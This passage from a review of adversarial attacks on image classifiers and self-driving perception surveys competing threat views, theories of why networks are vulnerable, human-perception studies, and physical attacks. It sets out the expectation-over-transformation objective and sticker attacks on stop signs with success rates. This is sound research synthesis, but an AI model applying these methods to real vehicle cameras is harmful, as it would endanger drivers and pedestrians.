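Later measurements partly support this view. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that none of the published attacks they tested made a simulated car run a stop sign. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested existing attacks on four commercial car models and found that 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect.

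Both papers also report attacks that worked. Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned an attack for the whole driving system, and it often made the simulated car run the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that an existing attack could work every time against certain functions of commercial cars, and they still describe such attacks as cheap and easy to deploy. Four researchers, Ningfei Wang, Yunpeng Luo, Takami Sato and Qi Alfred Chen, co-wrote both papers and the survey by Shen and colleagues. They have published some of the strongest evidence that attacks fail, but they still treat the threat as real.

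### The case that thin training data is the deeper problem

The third view is that self-driving cars fail mainly in situations that are rare in their training data. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain very little information about them.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common in the world. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently never trained on rainy days or construction zones.

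Familiar things can also combine into an edge case, even for a network trained on many images of stop signs, poles and pedestrians. At a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go once the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the post. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

In an earlier talk in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) shows why testing may not solve the problem. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally likely kinds of surprise, they will see each kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up once in 100 billion miles, and the test reveals about 1 per cent of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million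 miles to 1.01 million.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, likewise argue that rare scenarios together account for most of the safety risk, and that adding more data alone is too slow. They work at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, and their article promotes an in-house tool for finding such scenarios. They are more hopeful than Koopman, who doubts that developers can ever catch enough edge cases and expects robotaxis to depend on remote human assistants for a long time.

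These arguments are about safety, not attackers. Liu and Feng use "adversarial" to describe the manoeuvres of simulated drivers who behave dangerously to test a car. Koopman comes closest to discussing attacks, with a slide titled "Malicious Image Attacks Reveal Brittleness" that shows the altered photographs of Szegedy and colleagues. The next slide is about blur and haze, so Koopman is using the photographs as evidence that networks are fragile, not that anyone will attack them.

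The claim that an attacker can exploit the same gaps goes a step further. Some authors treat the two problems together. The Joint Research Centre warns that poor generalisation can make a vehicle malfunction either in natural conditions or under attack. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts adversarial attacks and natural changes in the data as "safety-critical scenarios".

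For the step to work, an attacker must be able to find a gap, recreate the situation on a road and rely on the car to fail again. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's work gives some support to the last condition, because the failures they worry about recur across many variations of a scene. Recreating the scene may be harder. Their example is a motorcyclist lying in the road, which is much harder to stage than a stray cardboard box.

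The rarity of a dangerous arrangement of objects doesn't protect cars if someone can stage it. A car might encounter the arrangement by chance once in 100 billion miles, but if someone sets it up at a junction, every passing car will encounter it.

However, a lack of training data may not explain why tiny perturbations fool networks. A slightly perturbed stop sign has almost the same pixel values as the many ordinary stop signs in a training set. Whether the perturbed sign also counts as a gap in the data depends on why networks are vulnerable.

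### Six questions that divide the views

The table lists the answers to expect under each view. Under the thin-data view, the answers on physical conditions and commercial systems assume that attackers can exploit the gaps, which the safety authors do not claim.

| Question | The threat is live | Mostly confined to the laboratory | Thin training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the weakness exist? | Networks learn brittle patterns, whatever their training set | Attacks exploit narrow conditions that seldom last on a road | The training data contain too few similar situations |
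| Does it survive the physical world? | Yes, if the attacker designs for changing distance, angle and light | Rarely for a whole approach to a sign | Yes for unusual objects, which need no delicate pattern |
| Does it reach closed commercial systems? | Yes, through surrogate models | Only occasionally, and unpredictably | Yes, where the maker's data have the same gaps |
| Does it change driving? | Yes, if the attacker takes the whole car into account | Seldom, because the rest of the car absorbs most errors | Yes, when the car keeps misreading the scene |
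| Do more data or defences remove it? | No, they only make attacks harder | Safeguards against ordinary errors do most of the work | Well-chosen data help, but some gaps remain |
| Who would attack? | Anyone with a motive and cheap materials | Hardly anyone, since easier methods exist | Nobody has to, because accidents expose the same gaps |

Some of these answers are compatible. Someone who thinks sabotage is unlikely can still expect cars to fail when they meet an overturned truck. The questions about the physical world, commercial systems and driving form a sequence, since an attack on a commercial car has to work in the physical world, then fool the car's system, then affect how it drives. The question of who would attack is separate, because a car can be vulnerable even if nobody wants to attack it.

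The three views disagree most about the remedy, which depends partly on why the weakness exists. A developer could add many thousands of defaced stop signs to the training set. If the only problem was too few examples, new patterns on stop signs should rarely fool the retrained network. If the weakness comes from how networks learn, an attacker who studies the retrained network should still be able to find a pattern that works.

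## Why changes people cannot see flip a classification

More than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers still disagree about why they exist. Any explanation has to account for why a tiny calculated change can flip a network's answer when much stronger random noise does not, and why a change computed on one network often fools another. The proposed explanations differ on whether collecting more images would help.

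### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues expected a network that labels a photograph correctly to give the same label to any image very close to it. Their searches kept finding exceptions, called adversarial examples. They suggested that these sit in "pockets" in the space of possible images, so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though almost every image has one nearby. They compared them to the rational numbers. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, yet there are fractions as close to it as you like. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how common adversarial examples are.

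Results with random noise fit this explanation. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, the researchers added noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, but a network still labelled 51 per cent of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Their transfer results fit the pocket explanation less well, because networks trained on different images shared much of the same weakness. The researchers split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. If the pockets were accidents of one training run, a perturbation computed for a network trained on the first half should not affect a network trained on the second. At its original size, about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation had little effect, and the second network misclassified 5.9 per cent of the altered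 test digits, against 2.4 per cent with random noise of similar strength. When the researchers enlarged the perturbation to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 per cent, while equally strong noise produced 2.7 per cent.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of an ImageNet network could magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, the limit for the whole network, is almost 800,000. This doesn't prove that any real perturbation grows that much, but small limits would have ruled out adversarial examples.

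### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues replied that nearly linear behavior is enough to make a network vulnerable, even without pockets. Developers build networks mostly from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train, and a linear model with enough inputs is vulnerable. In the earlier example with three pixels, the attack moved the score by the budget times the sum of the weights' sizes. With n inputs, an average weight size of m and a budget of ε, the score moves by ε·m·n, which grows with the size of the image even though the budget does not.

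An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 inputs. Suppose the average weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker may change each value by one brightness step, so that ε is 1/255. Each input then adds only 0.00004 to the score, but together they add

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If each value instead moves one step up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. For weights of similar size, the typical total is ε·m·√n, or about 0.015. The calculated change has √n times the effect, which is about 388 times for n = 150,528. To typically match it, random changes would have to move each value by about 388 steps, but the scale has only 255.

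Suppose the score is the difference between a network's raw scores for "stop sign" and "yield sign", and the network starts out 99 per cent confident in "stop sign". Lowering the difference by 5.9 divides the odds by about 365 and cuts the confidence to 21 per cent, whereas lowering it by 0.015 leaves the confidence at just under 99 per cent.

The weight of 0.01 is only an illustration. A network with more inputs may well have smaller weights, and then the total gain would not grow in proportion to the size of the image. But the ratio between the effects of calculated and random changes, which explains why noise is so harmless, does not depend on the average size of the weights.

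Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by moving an image further and further in the direction of the attack. The network's raw scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. The adversarial images therefore formed one broad region, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they lie in fine pockets. Random noise still misses such a region because, in a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the attack direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes the same geometry. The boundary between two labels is far from a typical image in most random directions, but for almost every image it is very close in some directions.

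The linear account could also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier, shifting an image in a direction that fools one should also fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and gave the altered digits to two simpler models, a linear one and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to images near certain stored points. When the deep network and the linear model both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. When the deep network and the radial basis function network both made a mistake, the figure was 54.3 per cent. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

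An ensemble of twelve networks got 91.1 per cent of adversarial digits wrong. This is evidence against the explanation that each network merely has its own quirks, because averaging several networks should cancel those out. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 per cent, about the same as without the noise. A radial basis function network got 55.4 per cent of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. Such networks generalise poorly, which is why developers don't use them instead.

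The main objection to the linear account is that an attacker would gain nothing from taking several steps if networks were perfectly linear. Salvatore and colleagues point out that projected gradient descent, which takes several steps, works much better than the one-step method on real networks, so the networks' curvature must matter too. The linear account also explains only how thousands of tiny changes can add up, not why training gives a network weights that respond to patterns no person would use.

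### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer one explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that do predict the label, and that networks learn to use them because this improves their accuracy in training. They write that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other predictive pattern.

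"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to indicate the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has applied the worst permitted perturbation δ to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. If the attacker could make only small changes, the shape of a stop sign would be robust, but a faint, fine-grained texture that happened to be more common in photographs of stop signs would be non-robust, because the attacker could erase or reverse it.

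Their best-known experiment tests whether such features exist. The researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new class at random, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as that class. They then relabelled the image to match, so a picture that still looked like a cat to a person might be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

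The new network labelled 63.3 per cent of the test images correctly. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise, it should have done little better than chance, which is 10 per cent. The perturbations were the only systematic link between the training images and their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of dogs.

In a stricter version, the researchers chose the new label by a fixed rule; for example, every cat became a dog. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then wrongly call a clean picture of a cat a dog. The trained network still classified 43.7 per cent of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, random relabelling gave 87.9 per cent and fixed relabelling gave 64.4 per cent.

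Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the non-robust features from the training set. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until a robust network's internal response to it matched its response to the original. The new image should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A second network, trained on these images in the ordinary way, was accurate and considerably more robust than usual. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead of a robust one, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Because the training method was the same in both cases, the weakness is at least partly a property of the data.

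On this account, perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same faint patterns. The researchers trained five network designs on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by attacks computed on the original network.

The 63.3 per cent figure slightly overstates how much a network can learn from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that some visible features leak into the randomly relabelled set and account for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed-rule version avoids this problem because its visible features point to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. A network cannot learn anything useful from those examples, and they did not transfer to other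 networks. Non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, and probably the main cause of transferable ones, but some adversarial examples are closer to ordinary bugs.

### Why robustness takes more images

A network might rely on fragile patterns because its training set is too small to teach it anything better. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied this with a model simple enough for proofs. Each image is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, whose centres are θ and −θ. An image is its class's centre plus independent random noise in every entry:

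x = y·θ + noise, with y = +1 or −1

This is the Gaussian model, named after the bell-shaped distribution of the noise. The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size. The noise can be much larger, up to a constant times the fourth root of d, which is about 20 for an image with 150,528 values.

Even so, a single labelled image is enough to build a classifier with an error rate of at most 1 per cent. The classifier uses that image as its list of weights, with the sign reversed if the image belongs to the second class. Nearly every weight is badly wrong, but the errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up thousands of products.

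An attacker can prevent them from cancelling. As in the linear calculation, a perturbation shifts the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, and the noise in the weights makes that sum much larger than it needs to be. Averaging many labelled images reduces the noise. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of images needed for a robust error rate of 1 per cent is at most a constant times

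ε²·√d

except for very small budgets, for which one image is still enough. They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²·√d / log d images, the robust error rate is close to one half, which a classifier could achieve by always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, the gap between ordinary and robust learning therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. That root is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images and 388 for images of 224 by 224 pixels. Because the constants are unknown, these are not counts of images. They show only that the larger format would need about seven times as many.

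The lower bound holds for this model, but other kinds of data can behave differently. In a second model, every value is either fully black or fully white. Rounding each altered value to the nearer extreme removes the perturbation entirely, so one labelled image is again enough. On real data, adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Road scenes contain many intermediate shades, so they should behave more like CIFAR-10.

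Experiments with training sets of different sizes agreed with the theory. On a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a network on adversarial examples until it resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images. It labelled 87 per cent of new, unaltered images correctly but resisted attacks on only 47 per cent of new images. The network could represent a robust rule for its training images, but that rule did not carry over to new ones, which is a kind of failure that more data can reduce.

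### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A layer of 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, one active feature slightly activates others. This does little harm as long as few features are active at once, because the network can learn to filter out weak signals.

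An attacker can activate many features at once. If a layer of 20 neurons represents 100 features equally strongly, simple geometry forces any two of them to overlap by at least 0.2 on average (as a root mean square). Suppose the attacker changes each of the other 99 features by only 0.05, always in the direction that raises a chosen target. The target then rises by about

99 × 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 1

as if the feature were fully present. This is much like the linear calculation for pixels, but here the small contributions come from overlapping features.

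Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy models that compressed 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tried to reconstruct all 100. They controlled superposition by varying how often features were present in the data. A model gains little from packing in extra features when every feature is always present, but it packs in many when most are usually absent. They trained 30 models across this range and attacked each with an L2 budget of 10 per cent of the average input's size.

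The models with more superposition were more vulnerable, apart from a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing how often features appear also changes the data the attack is tested on, so this result alone could be misleading. Gorton and Lewis argue that any such bias should work against their finding.

The researchers then intervened in the other direction by training new models on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These models were more robust and packed in fewer features per hidden unit than ordinary models trained on the same data. In the pair of models they examined in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary one. But the robust models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of packing cannot fully explain robustness. The researchers suspect that the arrangement of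 the features also matters.

The evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is weaker. Nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether greater robustness reduces it. They couldn't measure superposition directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that try to break a layer's activity down into separate features, and used the reconstruction error as a stand-in. The error was smaller for networks trained to withstand larger attacks. Less superposition would explain this, but so would any other change that made the networks' activity easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of one. They regard superposition as at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. The toy models support the first claim well, but the second is still a conjecture.

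In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), the independent researcher Elimadi trained the same toy model on adversarial examples to find out why this reduces superposition. The robust versions stopped representing some of the features. To find out which ones, Elimadi built a dataset with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The weak features stood in for the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. At all four sparsity levels tested, the model trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary model kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

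The result connects the two accounts because non-robust features crowd the network, and a network that gives them up has less overlap to exploit. But the set-up makes this outcome likely. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input's size, and because the strong features dominate that average, the budget is several times larger than the highest value a weak feature can reach. An attacker could swamp any weak feature, so a model trained under attack gains little by keeping it. The toy model also reconstructs its inputs instead of classifying them, so its weak features do not predict a label the way those in photographs do. Elimadi calls the imitation an approximation and says the next step is to test real networks.

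### Regions that nearly fill the space of images

For each class, such as "cat", Salvatore and colleagues consider all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90 per cent confidence. To sample these images, they start from random coloured noise and adjust the pixels until the confidence passes the threshold. They then measure the number of independent directions in which the samples vary.

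One of their measures is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure of dimension equals 1 if the samples all lie along one line, and equals the full number of dimensions if they vary equally in all of them. For a conventionally trained network on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions, the region the network assigns to a class has about 3,060. Real photographs of a class have about 10 by the same measure, and about 20 by another based on distances between neighbouring samples. On ImageNet, the network's regions have more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs.

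Nearly all of the images in these regions look like noise to a person. A region that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every point, so a photograph of a truck is close to the region for "cat". In a simplified model that replaces the real regions with ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has a few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. The squared distance between two random images is about 512.

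If this explanation is right, robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues checked 18 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70 per cent, and found that the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose. Random images were also further from the lower-dimensional regions. The regions of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions, about 25 times as many as real photographs by the same measure. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, such as horse, dog and deer, the adjusted noise became recognisable to a person.

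These correlations do not show that shrinking the regions would by itself make a network robust, because none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have low-dimensional regions. The two measurements also overlap. Every sample starts as random noise, so if the region lies close to all noise images, the samples will be almost as scattered as the noise. A high dimension is then partly another sign of a short distance. Still, the researchers found that distances from real photographs closely tracked those from noise, so the closeness is not limited to meaningless images.

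Szegedy and colleagues proposed that wrongly labelled images are rare exceptions scattered among correctly labelled ones. In this account, the exceptions are instead the images that a person would recognise, and the network confidently labels a vast space of images that mean nothing to us.

These explanations are compatible. A network can learn faint but predictive patterns, store them in overlapping directions and respond to them almost linearly. Its class regions would then extend far beyond real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues note that researchers have not reached a consensus, and no experiment on a full-sized network has yet shown how much each mechanism contributes.

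### Why people do not notice

A change of two brightness levels turns a mid-grey value of 128 into 126 or 130. A typical perturbation raises some pixels and lowers others nearby, so at a normal viewing distance the eye blurs many of the changes together. The rest looks like slight grain or traces of image compression. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) mentions a famous perturbation that is even smaller. It makes the network classify a panda as a gibbon, yet it is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

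A perturbation's visibility also depends on the background, which the norms ignore. The same pixel mask may show up as a faint texture on clear sky or a plain sign but vanish on gravel or leaves. The norms also don't measure a perturbation's effect on a network, since turning it upside down before adding it leaves every norm unchanged but largely removes that effect. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list alternatives to the norms, including distances based on what people perceive.

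Elsayed and colleagues also point out that an adversarial example only has to cause a mistake. It can be visible, like a sticker on a road sign.

Human vision differs from a neural network in several ways that could protect people from adversarial images. The eye has high resolution only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, while a network receives equally sharp pixels everywhere. The eye also moves around a scene. The brain's visual areas have many more feedback connections than forward ones, while the networks that Elsayed and colleagues studied pass information only forward. To test whether people are immune, the researchers removed some of these advantages.

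Researchers gave ten networks a layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does, then computed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. They showed each picture to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns that cut short further processing. The participants chose between two options, such as cat or dog. Each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness levels, which made the changes visible, but people with unlimited time still recognised the original object. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation vertically, which degrades the picture about as much without pushing the networks towards the wrong class.

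The perturbations did influence people's choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, gives figures for an experiment of this design, also with 38 people. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one. Part of this increase may arise because a perturbation with a budget of 32 levels can cover up details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Another group, given unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, still made more errors with the adversarial version, 13.5 per cent against 8.9 per cent.

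Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with smaller changes and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In the most convincing experiment, the photograph showed neither of two classes, and the researchers had perturbed one copy towards each class. Participants' answers differed systematically depending on which class the question named, so they could not have been picking the sharper or less distorted picture every time.

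Even perturbations of at most two levels out of 255 had a measurable but very small effect on people. Participants chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A neural network not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. When people only had to say what a picture showed, they made few errors even with perturbations of up to 16 levels.

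People's sensitivity to these perturbations supports the view that the perturbations carry some real information about the target class, since a quirk of one network's weights should not influence people at all. It gives no reason to think that a driver would misread a sign. People seem to register the faint pattern but give it almost no weight against the visible object, while it can determine a network's classification. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because people learn from much richer experience than still photographs, use vision for many tasks besides naming objects, and perceive a scene as solid objects in three dimensions.

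*Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can, to some extent, guess how a machine will classify such images, including altered handwritten digits. However, as many as 14 per cent of the pixels in those digits had changed, often in important places. People who guess a machine's answer also do not necessarily misread the image themselves.

### Whether more training data would help

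The accounts lead to different predictions about what would happen if a developer collected many more photographs of stop signs. Most of the accounts leave these predictions implicit, so the table gives what seems to follow from each.

| Account | Would more ordinary photographs help? | What should help instead |
|---|---|---|
| Rare pockets | Hardly, because ordinary photographs almost never fall into a pocket | Searching for the pockets and training on what turns up |
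| Near-linear behaviour | Little, because networks trained on different images learn similar weights | Networks that respond less linearly |
| Non-robust features | Little, because the fragile patterns also predict the label in the new photographs | Data in which those patterns no longer predict the label |
| Too few samples | Yes, but robustness takes many more than ordinary accuracy does | Data with a simpler structure, such as pure black and white |
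| Superposition | Unclear, since varied photographs may add features that compete for the same neurons | More neurons, or fewer features to represent |
| High-dimensional regions | Only if the data shrink the regions | Training that confines each class to realistic images |

The best evidence against relying on ordinary photographs comes from CLIP, a model trained on an enormous collection of images and text to match one with the other. Salvatore and colleagues found that the regions of images CLIP matched to a text still filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The region for a string of random letters was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". However, Veerabadran and colleagues cite two studies in which networks trained on larger collections resisted attacks better. In the house-number experiments of Schmidt and colleagues, robust accuracy also rose with the number of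 images, although the most robust networks had trained on adversarial examples as well. More images seem to help most when the training method already penalises fragile patterns.

According to Schmidt and colleagues, the training data lacks enough examples of familiar things, and the number needed grows with the camera's resolution. This differs somewhat from the shortage of rare situations that worries Koopman and others who study road safety. A developer could photograph every strange object on the road and still have a network that misreads a slightly altered stop sign.

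## Whether perturbations survive printing, distance and light

A perturbation computed digitally consists of exact pixel values. An attacker beside a road can only change an object or the light that falls on it, and cannot directly set the pixel values that the camera records.

### Between the printer and the network

Printing alters the perturbation, because a printer cannot produce every colour and gets others slightly wrong. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists these printing limits among the obstacles to a physical attack, along with dirt on the sign or camera and changes in distance, angle, light and weather. Many digital attacks alter the whole image, but a physical attacker cannot alter the background behind a sign.

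A camera captures less detail of a sign from farther away. If the camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide is 152 pixels wide in the image at 5 metres, and each pixel covers half a centimetre of the sign. At 30 metres, the sign is only about 25 pixels wide and each pixel covers 3 centimetres, so any finer pattern blends into an average. Viewing the sign from 60 degrees off head-on halves its apparent width.

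Blur averages neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation raises one pixel by eight brightness levels and lowers the next by eight, a blur that mixes the two equally cancels both changes. Noise removal and compression inside the camera can have a similar effect. Dim light shrinks the difference between the pixels unless the camera compensates.

Some perturbations survive printing, distance and lighting under easy conditions. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier through a phone camera. But Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that the phone faced the prints almost head-on. In a car camera's view, a sign's size and angle change as the car approaches.

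### The first printed signs fail

Lu and colleagues argued from two experiments that a majority vote over video frames would defeat such attacks. In the first, they photographed stop signs from a car window and used three standard methods to compute perturbations against YOLO, a widely used detector. For one of these, the fast gradient sign method, they let each pixel value change by up to 51 levels, about six times the usual limit, to give the attacks a good chance. They then printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away.

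At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs but only 29 per cent of those perturbed by a method that takes repeated gradient steps. At 1.5 metres, it found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the perturbed ones. The perturbation made almost no difference at that distance, but the detector was already missing nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs, so there were fewer detections for the attack to prevent.

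Greater distance did not always weaken the perturbations. The researchers also computed perturbations against a sign classifier, and these had coarser patterns. Those made with the fast gradient sign method did more harm at 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. At 1.5 metres, the detector found 7 per cent of the perturbed signs and 30 per cent of the unaltered ones, compared with 47 and 67 per cent at 0.5 metres. Each perturbation seems to work best within a certain range of distances.

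For the second experiment, the researchers attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove along a road towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector did not control the car. It rarely misread the perturbed signs, though it once detected a sports ball for two frames, which the researchers attributed to low resolution and ordinary error.

Lu and colleagues conceded that they had tested viewing angle only briefly. Their attack on the detector also targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign, so a more focused attack might have been more effective. None of their methods accounted for changing distance when computing the perturbation. They left open whether anyone could make a perturbation that worked under most viewing conditions.

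### Optimising over many simulated views

Athalye and colleagues found a way to do this, which they called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for a perturbation that works well on average over many simulated views of an object, instead of one that works in a single picture:

maximise E [ log P(y′ | t(x + δ)) − λ · d(t(x + δ), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or brightness, or added noise. T specifies which transformations can occur and how likely each is, and E is the average over them. P is the probability that the network assigns to y′, the wrong label the attacker wants. The distance d measures how different the altered and original objects look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack. Athalye and colleagues measured d in a colour space designed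 so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

Taking the logarithm steers the search towards perturbations that work consistently. Suppose one perturbation gives the wanted label a probability of 99 per cent from nearby but 1 per cent from far away, while another gives it 60 per cent from both. The average logarithm is about −2.3 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so the second scores higher.

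At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of random transformations, calculates the gradient for each and uses the average to update the perturbation. To make a universal perturbation for a driving video, the attacker averages over recorded frames instead. For a solid object, a graphics program draws the object from random viewpoints. Each pixel in the drawing is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, so the attacker can calculate how changing those colours would change the network's output.

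"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports attacks on 1,000 flat images, each tested in simulation under 1,000 random transformations. The classifier gave the wrong label the attackers had chosen 96.4 per cent of the time. For 200 simulated solid objects, that rate averaged 83.4 per cent. The researchers then added camera noise, lighting and printing errors to the simulation, 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and recognised it in 2. It called the baseball an espresso in 59 and recognised it in 10.

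These were photographs of small objects, and the classifier was a general-purpose one with no connection to driving. Still, the results resolved the question Lu and colleagues had left open, at least for classifiers. A perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of conditions. By the researchers' measure, the average visible change was about 100 times greater for the simulated solid objects than for the flat images.

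### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same averaging to road signs. They combined simulated changes with real photographs taken at different distances, from different angles and in different light, because a simulation may miss physical effects. They also penalised colours that a printer would reproduce badly, and used a pixel mask to confine the changes to the sign. In the sticker versions, the mask made the changes resemble graffiti or abstract art.

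The researchers attacked two classifiers they had trained themselves, one on 17 common American signs and the other on German signs plus the American stop sign. For the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, started recording about 76 metres from the sign and drove towards it at up to 32 km/h. They then ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier labelled the sign as the speed limit they had picked in advance.

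| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Each stationary percentage is based on only 15 photographs. The graffiti stickers failed in five of them, all taken from within about 3 metres. The drive-by results are more direct evidence against Lu and colleagues' argument, because the classifier misread the sign in the same way in most frames of each drive towards it.

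Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that they had full access to the classifiers and had cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they cropped the images more randomly, the abstract-art stickers made one classifier give the chosen label in 70 per cent of cases and any wrong label in 90 per cent. For the other classifier, the figures were 60 and 100 per cent. The drive-by route was straight, and the researchers did not control the light.

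The sticker experiment also did not directly refute the result from Lu and colleagues, because it did not test detectors. However, Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method had fooled YOLO. Lu and colleagues later fooled YOLO and another standard detector with physical objects of their own. This surprised them because detectors place their boxes imprecisely, and they had expected that imprecision to disrupt the pattern.

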